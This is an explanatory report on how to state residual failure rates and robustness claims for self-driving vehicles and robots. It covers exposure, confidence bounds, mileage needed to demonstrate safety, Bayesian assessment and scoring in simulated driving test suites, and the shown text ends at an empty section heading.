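# Reporting remaining failure rates and limiting robustness claims in tests of self-driving vehicles and robots

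## What a failure rate and a robustness claim must specify

An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, without human supervision. Developers test these systems and other robots before release and keep measuring their performance afterwards. A system that has passed its tests still fails sometimes, and its residual failure rate is the number of these failures per unit of operation.

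Suppose a developer reports "no collisions in 100 test runs". A reader cannot tell what would have counted as a collision, how long a run was, or whether it rained. Suppose the developer instead reports that version 4.2 of the software drove 100 simulated runs of two miles each, on dry city streets in daylight at up to 30 mph, without touching any vehicle, person or fixed object. The developer also gives an upper confidence bound of about 3 collisions per 100 runs at 95% confidence, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at that confidence level. Both reports describe the same result, but only the second has enough detail for a reader to compare it with another system's result, or to see that it does not apply to a wet motorway at night.

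### Events, exposure and comparison rates

A failure event is the outcome that an evaluator counts, and the evaluator has to define it before counting starts, because words such as "crash" can be read in several ways. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of fifteen recommendations for comparing ADS crash records with human ones, describes a study of the robotaxi company Waymo in which 48% of the ADS crashes had an estimated change in speed on impact of less than 1 mph. Leaving those out would roughly halve the crash rate without any change in the driving. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, discarded roughly a quarter of Waymo's reported crashes in four cities because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or would not have been reported to the police.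 The comparison with human drivers then depended on which crashes they counted, since the same cars in the same cities had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes.

Exposure is the amount of operation over which the evaluator counts failures, measured in miles, hours, trials or encounters with a scenario. A count without exposure is easy to misread. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) takes Waymo's crash counts for June 2025 to April 2026 from the federal file of incident reports: 254 in San Francisco, 186 in Los Angeles, 134 in Phoenix and 74 in Austin. San Francisco has more than three times as many crashes as Austin, but the file contains no mileage, so nobody can tell from these counts where the cars drive worse. For this reason, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees,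 want every developer to publish its miles (*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*).

Some questions can be answered without exposure data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) finds that turns across another vehicle's path and single-vehicle crashes make up a far smaller share of ADS crashes than of human crashes. These shares would stay the same if a fleet's crashes of every type doubled, so they don't show how often the fleet crashes.

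A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure. In the RAVE checklist, Scanlon and colleagues recommend reporting crashes per mile because the inverse, miles per crash, is misleading. For example, one automated driving system might drive 1 million miles per crash where humans drive 750,000, and another might drive 500,000 where humans drive 250,000. Both systems drive 250,000 more miles per crash than humans, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

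Whether a failure rate is good depends on the benchmark, the human or other rate an evaluator compares it with. The two rates can be hard to match. An ADS company counts each time one of its vehicles crashes and divides by the miles those vehicles drove. Some published human figures count a collision between two cars once but include both cars' miles in the denominator. Scanlon and colleagues put the national rate per vehicle at 1.8 times the rate per crash, so comparing an ADS's per-vehicle rate with a human per-crash rate makes the ADS look nearly twice as bad as it should. Under-reporting also makes the ADS look worse, because fewer than half of human crashes with injury or property damage are reported to the police.

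Where a fleet drives can bias a comparison with human drivers in either direction. The Waymo paper by Scanlon and colleagues cites a study of an ADS in San Francisco whose early test areas had a lower human crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the fleet moved into denser streets, where the human crash rate was over 30% above the county's. Comparing the fleet with a single county-wide rate would have made it look too safe in the early period and not safe enough in the later one.

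### Per trial, per mile and per scenario

Evaluators report failures in three forms that look alike on the page:

- A failure probability per trial: a robot arm that drops the cup in 3 of 50 attempts fails in 6% of trials.
- A rate per mile: US roads had 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, by the figures in Scanlon and colleagues' Waymo paper.
- A probability given a scenario: a car that hits the dummy in 1 of 200 runs in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a van has a 0.5% chance of failing when that scenario arises.

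A per-scenario probability becomes a per-mile rate only through the frequency of the scenario. If scenario *i* arises *fᵢ* times per mile and the system fails in it with probability *pᵢ*, then

failure rate per mile = *f₁p₁* + *f₂p₂* + *f₃p₃* + …

with one term for every distinct scenario on the road. Take the pedestrian behind the van, and suppose that a car meets one every 10,000 miles. The scenario then contributes one collision per 2 million miles (1/10,000 × 1/200). In a district where it arises every 1,000 miles, the same software has one such collision per 200,000 miles. The sum also has terms for scenarios that no one has thought to test, and a tester who knows the failure probability in fifty scenarios very precisely still lacks the rate per mile if the frequencies, or the missing terms, are unknown.

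Per-trial failure rates have a related weakness, because they depend on what the experimenter counts as a trial. A robot that clears ten objects from a table in one trial has ten chances to drop something, so a 6% failure rate is harder to achieve on that task than in trials with a single cup.

### Operating conditions, scope and robustness

Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to operate. The common definition comes from the engineering standard SAE J3016, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats it. Standardland's *ODD* gives the examples of a feature that drives only in low-speed traffic on well-kept, access-controlled freeways in fair weather, and a vehicle that drives only within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. iTeh's *Road Vehicles* describes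 an international standard for writing an ODD in a common format, under which a system meant to drive everywhere has an unlimited ODD.

An operational design domain (ODD) limits the conditions in which a developer must show that a vehicle drives safely, but the developer must also show that the vehicle responds safely when those conditions end. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must drive safely within the defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state. If the developer cannot demonstrate enough safety within the conditions, it may have to narrow them. If the ODD covers only clear weather, a car that drives well on clear days but does not notice fog fails the detection requirement, and no amount of testing on clear days would reveal that failure.

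The scope of a claim is the set of conditions, system versions and failure events to which it applies. In the RAVE checklist, Scanlon and colleagues contrast two research questions. The first, whether an ADS is "safer than human drivers", doesn't specify the system, the outcome or the drivers. The second, which they consider better, is whether a particular ADS, carrying riders with no human at the wheel, has a lower rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same area. The second question still omits the software version, which matters because developers constantly change their systems. Crash data from all the miles a company has driven mix old versions with the current one, but data from the current version alone may cover too few miles to support a conclusion.

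Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions vary in stated ways. In addition to a rate, a robustness claim must therefore specify which conditions vary, over what range, and how large a drop in performance still counts as holding up. "The gripper is robust to lighting" specifies only the condition. "The gripper's success rate stays within five percentage points of its laboratory value between 200 and 1,000 lux, on the objects it was trained with" specifies all three, so a second laboratory could try to refute it. Claims also differ in the kind of variation they cover, such as small disturbances or entirely new places.

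Regulators write requirements of this form. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Commission's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, requires in its original text that a vehicle travelling in town at up to 60 km/h avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, whatever manoeuvre the vehicle is performing. The requirement applies only up to those speeds. The clause about manoeuvres is a robustness requirement, and testing a vehicle only while it drives straight ahead does not show that it meets that clause.

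### Why the remaining rate is never zero

Situations that nobody listed keep arising in traffic, and some leave no time to stop. The EU rules allow for this. The figures here are from the 2022 rules, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended. When another car cuts in, the vehicle must avoid it only if enough time remains before impact. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds, made up of 1.39 seconds for braking at 6 m/s² and a quarter of a second for the system to react and braking force to build up. If passengers are standing, the vehicle has to brake more gently and the limit rises to 3.63 seconds. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the vehicle can meet the requirement even if it hits them, as long as it cuts its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

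The European Commission allows an approval authority to accept a "residual level of safety risk". It calls a risk unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD, and gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per 10 million hours. This equals one death per 300 million miles at an average of 30 mph, but one per 150 million at 15 mph, so comparing the target with a per-mile rate requires knowing the average speed.

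The United Nations has taken a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, its forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, a lower standard than no risk at all. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs describes the drafts as relying less on strict pass/fail criteria than on in-service monitoring, the manufacturer's safety management and its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The regulation is not yet in force. Under the notification by the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties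 object within six months of 30 July 2026.

"Passed all tests", then, describes only the results on a particular list of tests. It includes no measure of exposure, and it depends on which tests someone chose. A suite of fifty scenarios may contain one left turn across oncoming traffic, while a city taxi makes dozens a day.

### How an accurate report misleads

A report can mislead its readers without saying anything false, and omitting the uncertainty is probably the simplest way to do this. A system that fails once in every 100 runs, on average, has about a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, and its developer could then truthfully report no failures. Assumptions add uncertainty too. If an evaluator has to guess how many human crashes went unreported, the human crash rate used for comparison depends on that guess. The RAVE checklist by Scanlon and colleagues recommends that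 researchers rerun the analysis under different assumptions to show how much the result changes.

The developer may also have used the tests to build the system. If a developer runs the same test suite every night, fixes the failures and keeps the version that scores best, part of the resulting high score will not carry over to new cases. A held-out test avoids this problem, known as tuning to the test suite, because its cases played no part in training, design or the choice of version. A similar error can occur with road data. An analyst with enough miles can divide them by city, crash type and period until some subset looks good, and publish that one. In a Waymo paper, Scanlon and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish their comparison rates and planned outcomes in advance, ideally before the fleet has driven any miles. They have an interest in how such comparisons turn out, but this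 advice would constrain their own company as much as any other.

A claim can also go beyond the conditions tested. Early studies of ADS crash rates covered vehicles with a human supervisor at the wheel who could take over. Scanlon and colleagues consider it inappropriate to draw conclusions from them about vehicles that carry only passengers. They also object to inferring fewer deaths from a study that counted injury crashes of every severity, since minor and severe crashes have partly different causes, and a given percentage reduction in minor crashes does not imply the same reduction in severe ones. In all these cases, the original number may be sound even though the claim based on it is not.

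### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about residual failure comes from sources that differ in what they count and in who decides the conditions.

| Kind of evidence | What evaluators count | Exposure | Who controls the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed simulation suites | Collisions, traffic offences, unfinished routes | Routes or scenarios run | The suite's designers, who fix the cases in advance |
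| Generated rare scenarios | Collisions and near-collisions | Simulated encounters, which need weighting by real frequency | Whoever builds the scenario generator |
| Physical robot trials | Dropped objects, unfinished tasks | Trials | The experimenters, who also reset the scene |
| Tests under changed conditions | Failures at each altered setting | Trials or scenarios per setting | The testers, within the range they choose |
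| Road crash records | Crashes above a stated severity | Vehicle miles | Nobody fully; the operator chooses where and when to drive |
| Reports to regulators | Events that the reporting rule names, such as crashes or disengagements (occasions on which automated control ends during a test drive) | Often missing | Nobody fully; the regulator sets the reporting threshold |

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks the evidence from real operation. Regulatory monitoring makes operational events visible and incident reports help spot safety problems, but studies that relate crashes to exposure give stronger grounds for comparison. A mileage figure alone does not make a comparison valid if the human drivers drove on different roads or in different conditions.

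A tester who controls the conditions, as in a simulator, can stage the same near-miss a thousand times but has to guess how often it would happen in traffic. In road tests, events occur at their natural rate, which for deaths in the US in 2024 was about one per 83 million miles.

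## What a count of failures can prove

When failures are this rare, an evaluator usually has only a small count, often zero. Small counts depend heavily on luck, since two fleets with the same failure rate can drive the same distance and have different numbers of crashes. The evaluator therefore has to work out which failure rates could plausibly have produced the count.

### The chance of a given count

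Suppose that a robot arm fails with probability *p* on every trial and that no trial affects another. In three trials, the chance that it fails on the first and succeeds on the other two is *p*(1 − *p*)². The failure could just as well come second or third, so the chance of exactly one failure is 3*p*(1 − *p*)². The same reasoning for *k* failures in *n* trials gives the binomial distribution:

P(*k* failures) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

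Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* trials fail.

Driving does not divide naturally into trials, but an evaluator can cut *m* miles into *n* stretches so short that none contains more than one failure. If failures occur at a rate of *λ* per mile, each stretch contains one with probability *λm*/*n*. The chance that no stretch contains a failure is (1 − *λm*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−*λm*) as the stretches get shorter. Taking the same limit for other counts turns the binomial distribution into the Poisson distribution:

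P(*k* failures) = exp(−*λm*) × (*λm*)ᵏ / *k*!

The product *λm* is the expected number of failures. A fleet that averages two crashes per million miles has a 14% chance of driving a million miles without a crash and a 14% chance of crashing four or more times in that distance.

### Exact intervals

These formulas give the chance of each count when the failure rate is known, but an evaluator has to estimate the rate from the count. For failures counted over trials, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives a range for the rate. The upper end of the 95% interval is the value of *p* at which the observed count or fewer would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the value at which the observed count or more would have a 2.5% chance. An arm that drops the cup in 3 of 50 attempts has an observed failure rate of 6% and a 95% interval from 1.3% to 16.5%. The result is therefore compatible with a true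 rate as low as about one failure in 80 attempts or as high as about one in six.

Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses binomial probabilities rather than a bell-curve approximation. If evaluators repeated the experiment many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true probability.

The exact Poisson interval comes from the same two conditions, and most statistical software can compute it from the chi-squared distribution. With *k* failures in *m* miles, the lower end is χ²(0.025; 2*k*)/(2*m*) and the upper end is χ²(0.975; 2*k* + 2)/(2*m*), where the second number in each bracket is the degrees of freedom. In safety work, often only the upper end matters. The evaluator can then put the whole 5% there, which gives a one-sided upper confidence bound of χ²(0.95; 2*k* + 2)/(2*m*).

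| Failures observed | One-sided 95% upper bound on expected failures | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 to 3.69 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.03 to 5.57 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.62 to 8.77 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 4.80 to 18.39 |

Dividing these figures by the exposure gives failure rates. The upper bound is nearly five times the observed rate after one failure and 1.7 times after ten.

The chance of recording no failures is exp(−*λm*), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives *λ* = 2.996/*m*, or about 3 divided by the exposure. For trials, the equation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 2.95% for 100 runs without a failure. The earlier example of the simulated car rounded this to 3 collisions per 100 runs.

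### Tesla's 380,000 miles

On 22 July 2026, Tesla told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If that means no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.996/0.38, or about 7.9 per million miles.

*Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) cites the IIHS study's figure of 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles for human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.54 crashes in 380,000 miles and have a 21% chance of a clean record like Tesla's (exp(−1.54) = 0.21). At Waymo's rate of 1.28 per million miles, the chance is 61%. Tesla's record is therefore about three times as likely at Waymo's rate as at the human rate, which is some evidence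 in Tesla's favour, but not much.

A fleet must drive about 738,000 miles (2.996/4.06 million) without a police-reportable crash to bring the upper bound on its crash rate down to the human rate. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's fleet passed one million unsupervised miles by early September. If the fleet had no such crash in that distance, its upper bound would be 3.0 crashes per million miles, below the human rate.

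The comparison is valid only if "notable" and "police-reportable" cover the same events, and they probably don't. Teslarati's *Tesla flexes incredible Robotaxi metric that skeptics will hate* (2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, as saying that any reports were of others hitting Tesla's cars while they stood still. The human rate includes such crashes, because the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted every police-reportable crash in which a vehicle was involved, even if another car hit it from behind.

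Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows* (2026) describes one such crash, in which a pickup truck struck a Tesla robotaxi waiting at a stop sign in April. A safety monitor was aboard, so the crash is not part of the 380,000 miles. But if one similar crash within those miles was police-reportable, the count becomes one and the upper bound rises to 12.5 per million miles. Tesla could reasonably leave out crashes in which its car was stationary if they were also left out of the human rate.

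The same article describes a January crash in which a remote human operator took over a stopped Tesla robotaxi and drove it into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. A definition of "notable" would have to specify in advance whether such a crash counts as a system failure.

### How many miles for deaths

Deaths are much rarer than police-reportable crashes, so the distances are much longer. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the US research institute RAND, used the 2013 human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. For reported injuries, the same calculation gives 3.9 million miles. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance for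 deaths is 250 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock present these distances as lower bounds because the calculations are for vehicles that perform perfectly. A good system could easily fail the test. A fleet with half the human death rate would average about 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of none. Even a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would have at least one death in that distance about a quarter of the time.

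Showing an improvement of 20% takes billions of miles, because the evaluator has to tell two similar counts apart. Suppose that over some distance we would expect 54 deaths with human drivers and 43 with an ADS that is 20% safer, a difference of 11. A count with an average of 43 varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √43, or 6.6. For 95% confidence, the difference must be at least 1.645 standard deviations, which is also about 11. The test must therefore cover the distance over which we would expect 54 deaths with human drivers, which is about 5 billion miles at their rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

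Even then, the fleet has only about a 50% chance of passing, because its count will exceed 43 about half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would need more than 11 billion miles to raise that chance to 80%. For an improvement of 5%, it would need 215 billion.

These calculations also use the human drivers' fatality rate as if it were known exactly, which favours the ADS developer. The rate is an estimate, and it changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. An evaluator who allowed for this uncertainty would need even more miles.

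Young, a consultant, objects in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) that RAND's calculation relies on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small counts. Young uses an "exact mid-P" method for zero to ten fatal crashes and finds that fleets in California, the US and China would need to drive only millions of miles. A fleet in Sweden would need 1.9 billion because human drivers there have so few fatal crashes.

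The objection is correct for small counts, but it has little effect on RAND's estimates in the billions of miles. With 43 deaths, the exact upper bound is 55.4, so the exact method would require about 5.1 billion miles. Most of the disagreement arises because Young asks a different question, which is how far a fleet with few or no fatal crashes must drive to show any improvement. The mid-P method also requires fewer miles than the standard exact method because it counts only half the probability of the observed result. With no deaths, it lowers the upper bound from 3.0 to 2.3, which would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to 211 million, but it does not guarantee 95% coverage.

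Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March 2026, according to an analyst quoted in The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). A commercial service could therefore feasibly drive the shortest of RAND's distances for deaths. But Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could demonstrate before releasing its cars for consumer use, and most developers have still driven far fewer miles by then.

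### What the calculations assume

The Poisson model assumes that the failure rate stays constant over the whole distance, but software updates can change it. If the current version drove only the last 100,000 of a million miles without a failure, its upper bound is 30 failures per million miles, not the 3 calculated from the full million. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that the overall rate may change little from version to version if a simple safety subsystem catches most failures of the changing software. They offer this only as a first approximation, because each update also changes the failures that the subsystem has to catch.

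The model also assumes that a failure in one mile does not make a failure in another more likely. But cars in a fleet run the same software, so a map error or a flooded junction can cause several of them to crash in one evening. If each such cause produces five crashes on average before engineers fix it, a record with no crashes limits the rate of causes to about 3 divided by the exposure, and the rate of crashes to about 15 divided by the exposure. For Tesla's 380,000 miles, the upper bound would rise from 7.9 to 39 crashes per million miles.

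Finally, the miles driven have to resemble the miles that the claim is about. The Standard reported that Tesla's robotaxi service was often limited to outlying areas. The human rate of 4.06, however, comes from the areas where Waymo drives. If human drivers crash half as often in Tesla's quieter neighbourhoods, a fleet no better than them would have a 46% chance of a clean record over 380,000 miles, instead of 21%. If a fleet never drove in certain conditions, such as snow, the count gives no upper bound on its failure rate in them.

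Supervised miles are a special case of this problem. The Standard puts Tesla's total at 2.5 million paid miles, including the 380,000 without a monitor in the car. Using all of them would multiply the exposure by more than six, but the failure count would then measure the car and the monitor together.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced these limits decades before robotaxi testing began. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, or over a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

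The European Commission's indicative figure for automated vehicles, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, is less demanding. It lies at the edge of the range that Butler and Finelli call ultrareliability, below 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. By the zero-failure bound, an operator would need 30 million hours without a death to support the Commission's figure, or about 3.4 years of continuous driving by 1,000 vehicles. That is feasible for a large commercial fleet but not for a small test fleet before release.

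Engineers had hoped to save time with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from a program's improvement as testers find and fix its bugs. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. They assumed that this trend would continue. Testers would then have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years because it would appear so rarely.

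In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues tried growth models on 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and concluded that the models could help with planning tests. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions on extrapolations from such models.

Testing faster than real time can also shorten the tests of a system that receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that software with one input a month, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need an expected 16 days of testing. A flight control system takes in data ten times a second or more, so this method doesn't shorten its tests.

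Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* after considering more kinds of evidence. They argued that reliability growth models, testing, redundant design and good engineering practice each support claims only up to some limit. Combining them allows stronger claims, but these could still fall short of real requirements by several orders of magnitude. Society could then refuse to use such a system, accept it with limited confidence, or openly set a less strict requirement, at least at first.

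*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective by the same authors, complains that others had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence. Faster computers had since made very long simulated tests feasible, but a tester now has to trust the simulated environment and the procedure that decides whether each output was correct.

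Littlewood and Strigini argue that if a calculation shows weak grounds for confidence in a system before its release, the people deciding on the release should know that. They therefore reject two responses to this work. Some engineers want to give up on failure probabilities for software and rely on better development practices. Others want to keep certifying systems without demonstrating the required failure rate, because nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini's argument seems right, and the calculation is also the only way to compare what different practices achieve.

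### Conservative Bayesian inference

A count of failures in road tests leaves out what engineers know about a system from its design and from earlier checks. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. The assessor can then state, for example, that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below a given bound. A classical 95% confidence level instead means that if the rate were above the bound, the chance of a record this good would be at most 5%.

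When a test produces few or no failures, the Bayesian result depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor rarely has grounds for specifying a complete prior distribution. In Zhao and colleagues' method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal *ε*, and a lower limit on the failure rate any vehicle could have. The method then finds the prior that fits these statements and gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

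For a clean record, the worst case is easy to describe. Suppose that the claim is that the rate is below *p*. The worst prior puts all of the probability *θ* exactly at the goal *ε*, and puts the rest just above *p*, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* clean miles, the odds that the claim is true are then approximately

*θ*/(1 − *θ*) × exp(*n*(*p* − *ε*))

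The left-hand factor is the odds before any driving, and the exponential is the amount by which the miles driven multiply those odds. For 95% confidence, the product has to reach 19.

Zhao and colleagues set *p* at RAND's figure for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and *ε* at one hundredth of *p*. RAND's classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues' formula requires 69 million if the prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal is 90%, 273 million if it is 50%, and 476 million if it is 10%.

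The reduction in road testing depends on evidence collected beforehand. Zhao and colleagues envision a vehicle with a separate safety subsystem that brings it to a safe stop and is simple enough for engineers to verify by established methods. Simulated driving without failures and the record of similar verified systems would also count as evidence.

The obvious objection is that the result depends heavily on the prior. With 90% prior confidence, the odds start at 9 to 1, and the 69 million miles only have to multiply them by 2.1. With 95%, the odds start at 19 to 1 and the formula requires no driving. Anyone who can argue for a slightly higher *θ* can therefore avoid tens of millions of miles. It is also hard to see how a developer could be 90% sure, before road testing, that its car's death rate is one hundredth that of human drivers. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that beliefs of this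 form can be argued for in practice, but not necessarily for a goal that strict.

They answer the broader objection by arguing that other Bayesian methods also depend on the prior, but their assumptions are hidden in a mathematically convenient distribution that nobody has justified. Their own method makes the assumption visible and takes the worst case consistent with it. This is a real advantage over leaving the assumption unstated, but an unjustified *θ* will still give an unjustified answer. An assessor who uses the method should publish the result for several values of *θ*, including low ones.

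The method requires many more miles once people have died. RAND's 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement correspond to about 43 deaths. With that many deaths and 90% prior confidence, Zhao and colleagues' method needs 79 billion miles to support the same claim. The assessor's prior confidence was only in a goal rate a hundred times better than the human one, and 43 deaths are strong evidence against a rate that low. The worst-case prior assigns no probability to rates between that goal and the claimed 20% improvement.

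Zhao and colleagues also calculate how many more miles a vehicle needs when its software or city changes. Suppose a vehicle has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, and its developer wants to make the same claim in another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the vehicle needs no more miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% confidence, about 170 million. The 170 million figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor has no separate prior confidence in the vehicle's safety in the new city. The same numbers apply to a new software version.

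In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that attempts to use failure data conservatively can still produce dangerously optimistic conclusions when the records don't separate dangerous failures from safe ones. They consider a monitor that checks each manoeuvre an ADS plans and can block it. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. If the log records only that it failed four times in 50,000 decisions, the assessor doesn't know how many of the four were dangerous. Better logs would still leave some doubt, because after the monitor makes the car brake, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

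### What a report of a count has to state

A report should give the number of failures, the evaluator's definition of a failure, and the exposure. Leaving the exposure vague does as much damage as leaving the count vague. Tesla has claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but according to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, it was not immediately clear whether that total included supervised driving. Ten million unsupervised miles without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3 per million miles. If the unsupervised share were still 15%, as in July, the bound would be 2.0 per million miles.

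The report also has to name the interval method and the confidence level. For zero failures in 380,000 miles, the mid-P method gives an upper bound of 6.1 per million miles, the one-sided exact method 7.9 and the two-sided exact method 9.7, all at 95% confidence. The bell-curve formula gives an upper bound of zero, which is absurd, and Kalra and Paddock use it only when they expect more than 30 failures. They also mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components. At that level, the upper bound for Tesla's record would be 1.8 per million miles, and the company could present the record as proof that its cars do better than human drivers.

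The stopping rule, which determines when the evaluator stops counting, also changes the result. Suppose a fleet has one crash in a million miles. If the evaluator planned to stop at a million miles, the upper bound is 4.7 crashes per million miles. If the evaluator planned to stop at the first crash, and it came at exactly a million miles, the upper bound is 3.0.

The worst stopping rule is to keep testing until the result looks good. Suppose a fleet's true crash rate equals the human rate of 4.06 per million miles. Its operator checks at 738,000 miles and announces success if there have been no crashes. Otherwise it continues to 1.17 million miles and accepts one crash in total, and if necessary to 1.55 million and accepts two. Each check alone has a 5% chance of passing the fleet by luck, but the fleet's chance of passing at least one is about 9%, and further checks would raise it again.

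Tesla gave its 380,000-mile figure on a quarterly earnings call, so the timing probably did not depend on the record. The company could still have left the figure out if the quarter had gone badly. It could remove that doubt by committing in advance to publish the count on a fixed date, whatever the result.

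## Fixed driving test suites in simulation

In simulation, developers can test a system over as many miles as they need and stage crashes without hurting anyone. Much driving research therefore reports results from a fixed test suite, in which every system drives the same routes or plans a path through the same recorded scenes and receives a score. This makes systems easy to compare. But developers run the same cases many times while they build a system, so a higher score can overstate how much the driving has improved.

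### How runs become a score

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator that academic researchers use widely, and its developers run a public ranking called the CARLA Leaderboard. Under the current rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, a car's score on a route is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty factor:

penalty factor = 1 / (1 + *c₁n₁* + *c₂n₂* + …)

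Here *n* is the number of infractions of one type and *c* is the weight of that type. Hitting a pedestrian has a weight of 1.0, hitting another vehicle 0.7, running a red light 0.4 and running a stop sign 0.25. The overall score is the mean over all routes.

Suppose a car completes 20 routes and its only infraction is hitting a pedestrian. It scores 50 on that route and 100 on the others, for a mean of 97.5. A second car completes the same routes without hitting anyone but runs one stop sign on each of three routes. It scores 80 on those three, for a mean of 97.0, and ranks below the car that hit a pedestrian. The Leaderboard also reports infractions per kilometre, where a reader could find the collision, but it ranks entrants by the mean.

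Bench2Drive uses the same simulator but has 220 short routes of about 150 metres, each with one safety-critical scenario. It reports the driving score and also a success rate, the share of routes on which the car earns all 100 points. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of TransFuser++ (TF++), a research model that drives from camera images and lidar, a laser scan of its surroundings. Its driving score was 84 and its success rate 67%, so it earned an average of about 52 points on the routes it failed. It led the older models by a wide margin overall, but it succeeded on only 40% of the routes where the car has to give way. DriveAdapter, a model with half its overall success rate, succeeded on 50% of them.

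TF++ failed about 72 of the 220 routes, which together cover some 33 km, so it failed about twice per kilometre. Like any per-scenario result, this figure is not a crash rate for real roads.

Other suites use recordings of real driving. NAVSIM gives a model one recorded moment and scores its plan for the next four seconds. A plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero, and the suite averages the scores from thousands of moments. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 5,500 moments on straight roads and 2,400 in turns. The model AutoVLA scored 89 out of 100 on the whole suite, although 10% of its plans in turns left the drivable area. Only 1% of its plans on straight roads did, and straight-road moments make up most of the average.

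### Gaining points by stopping

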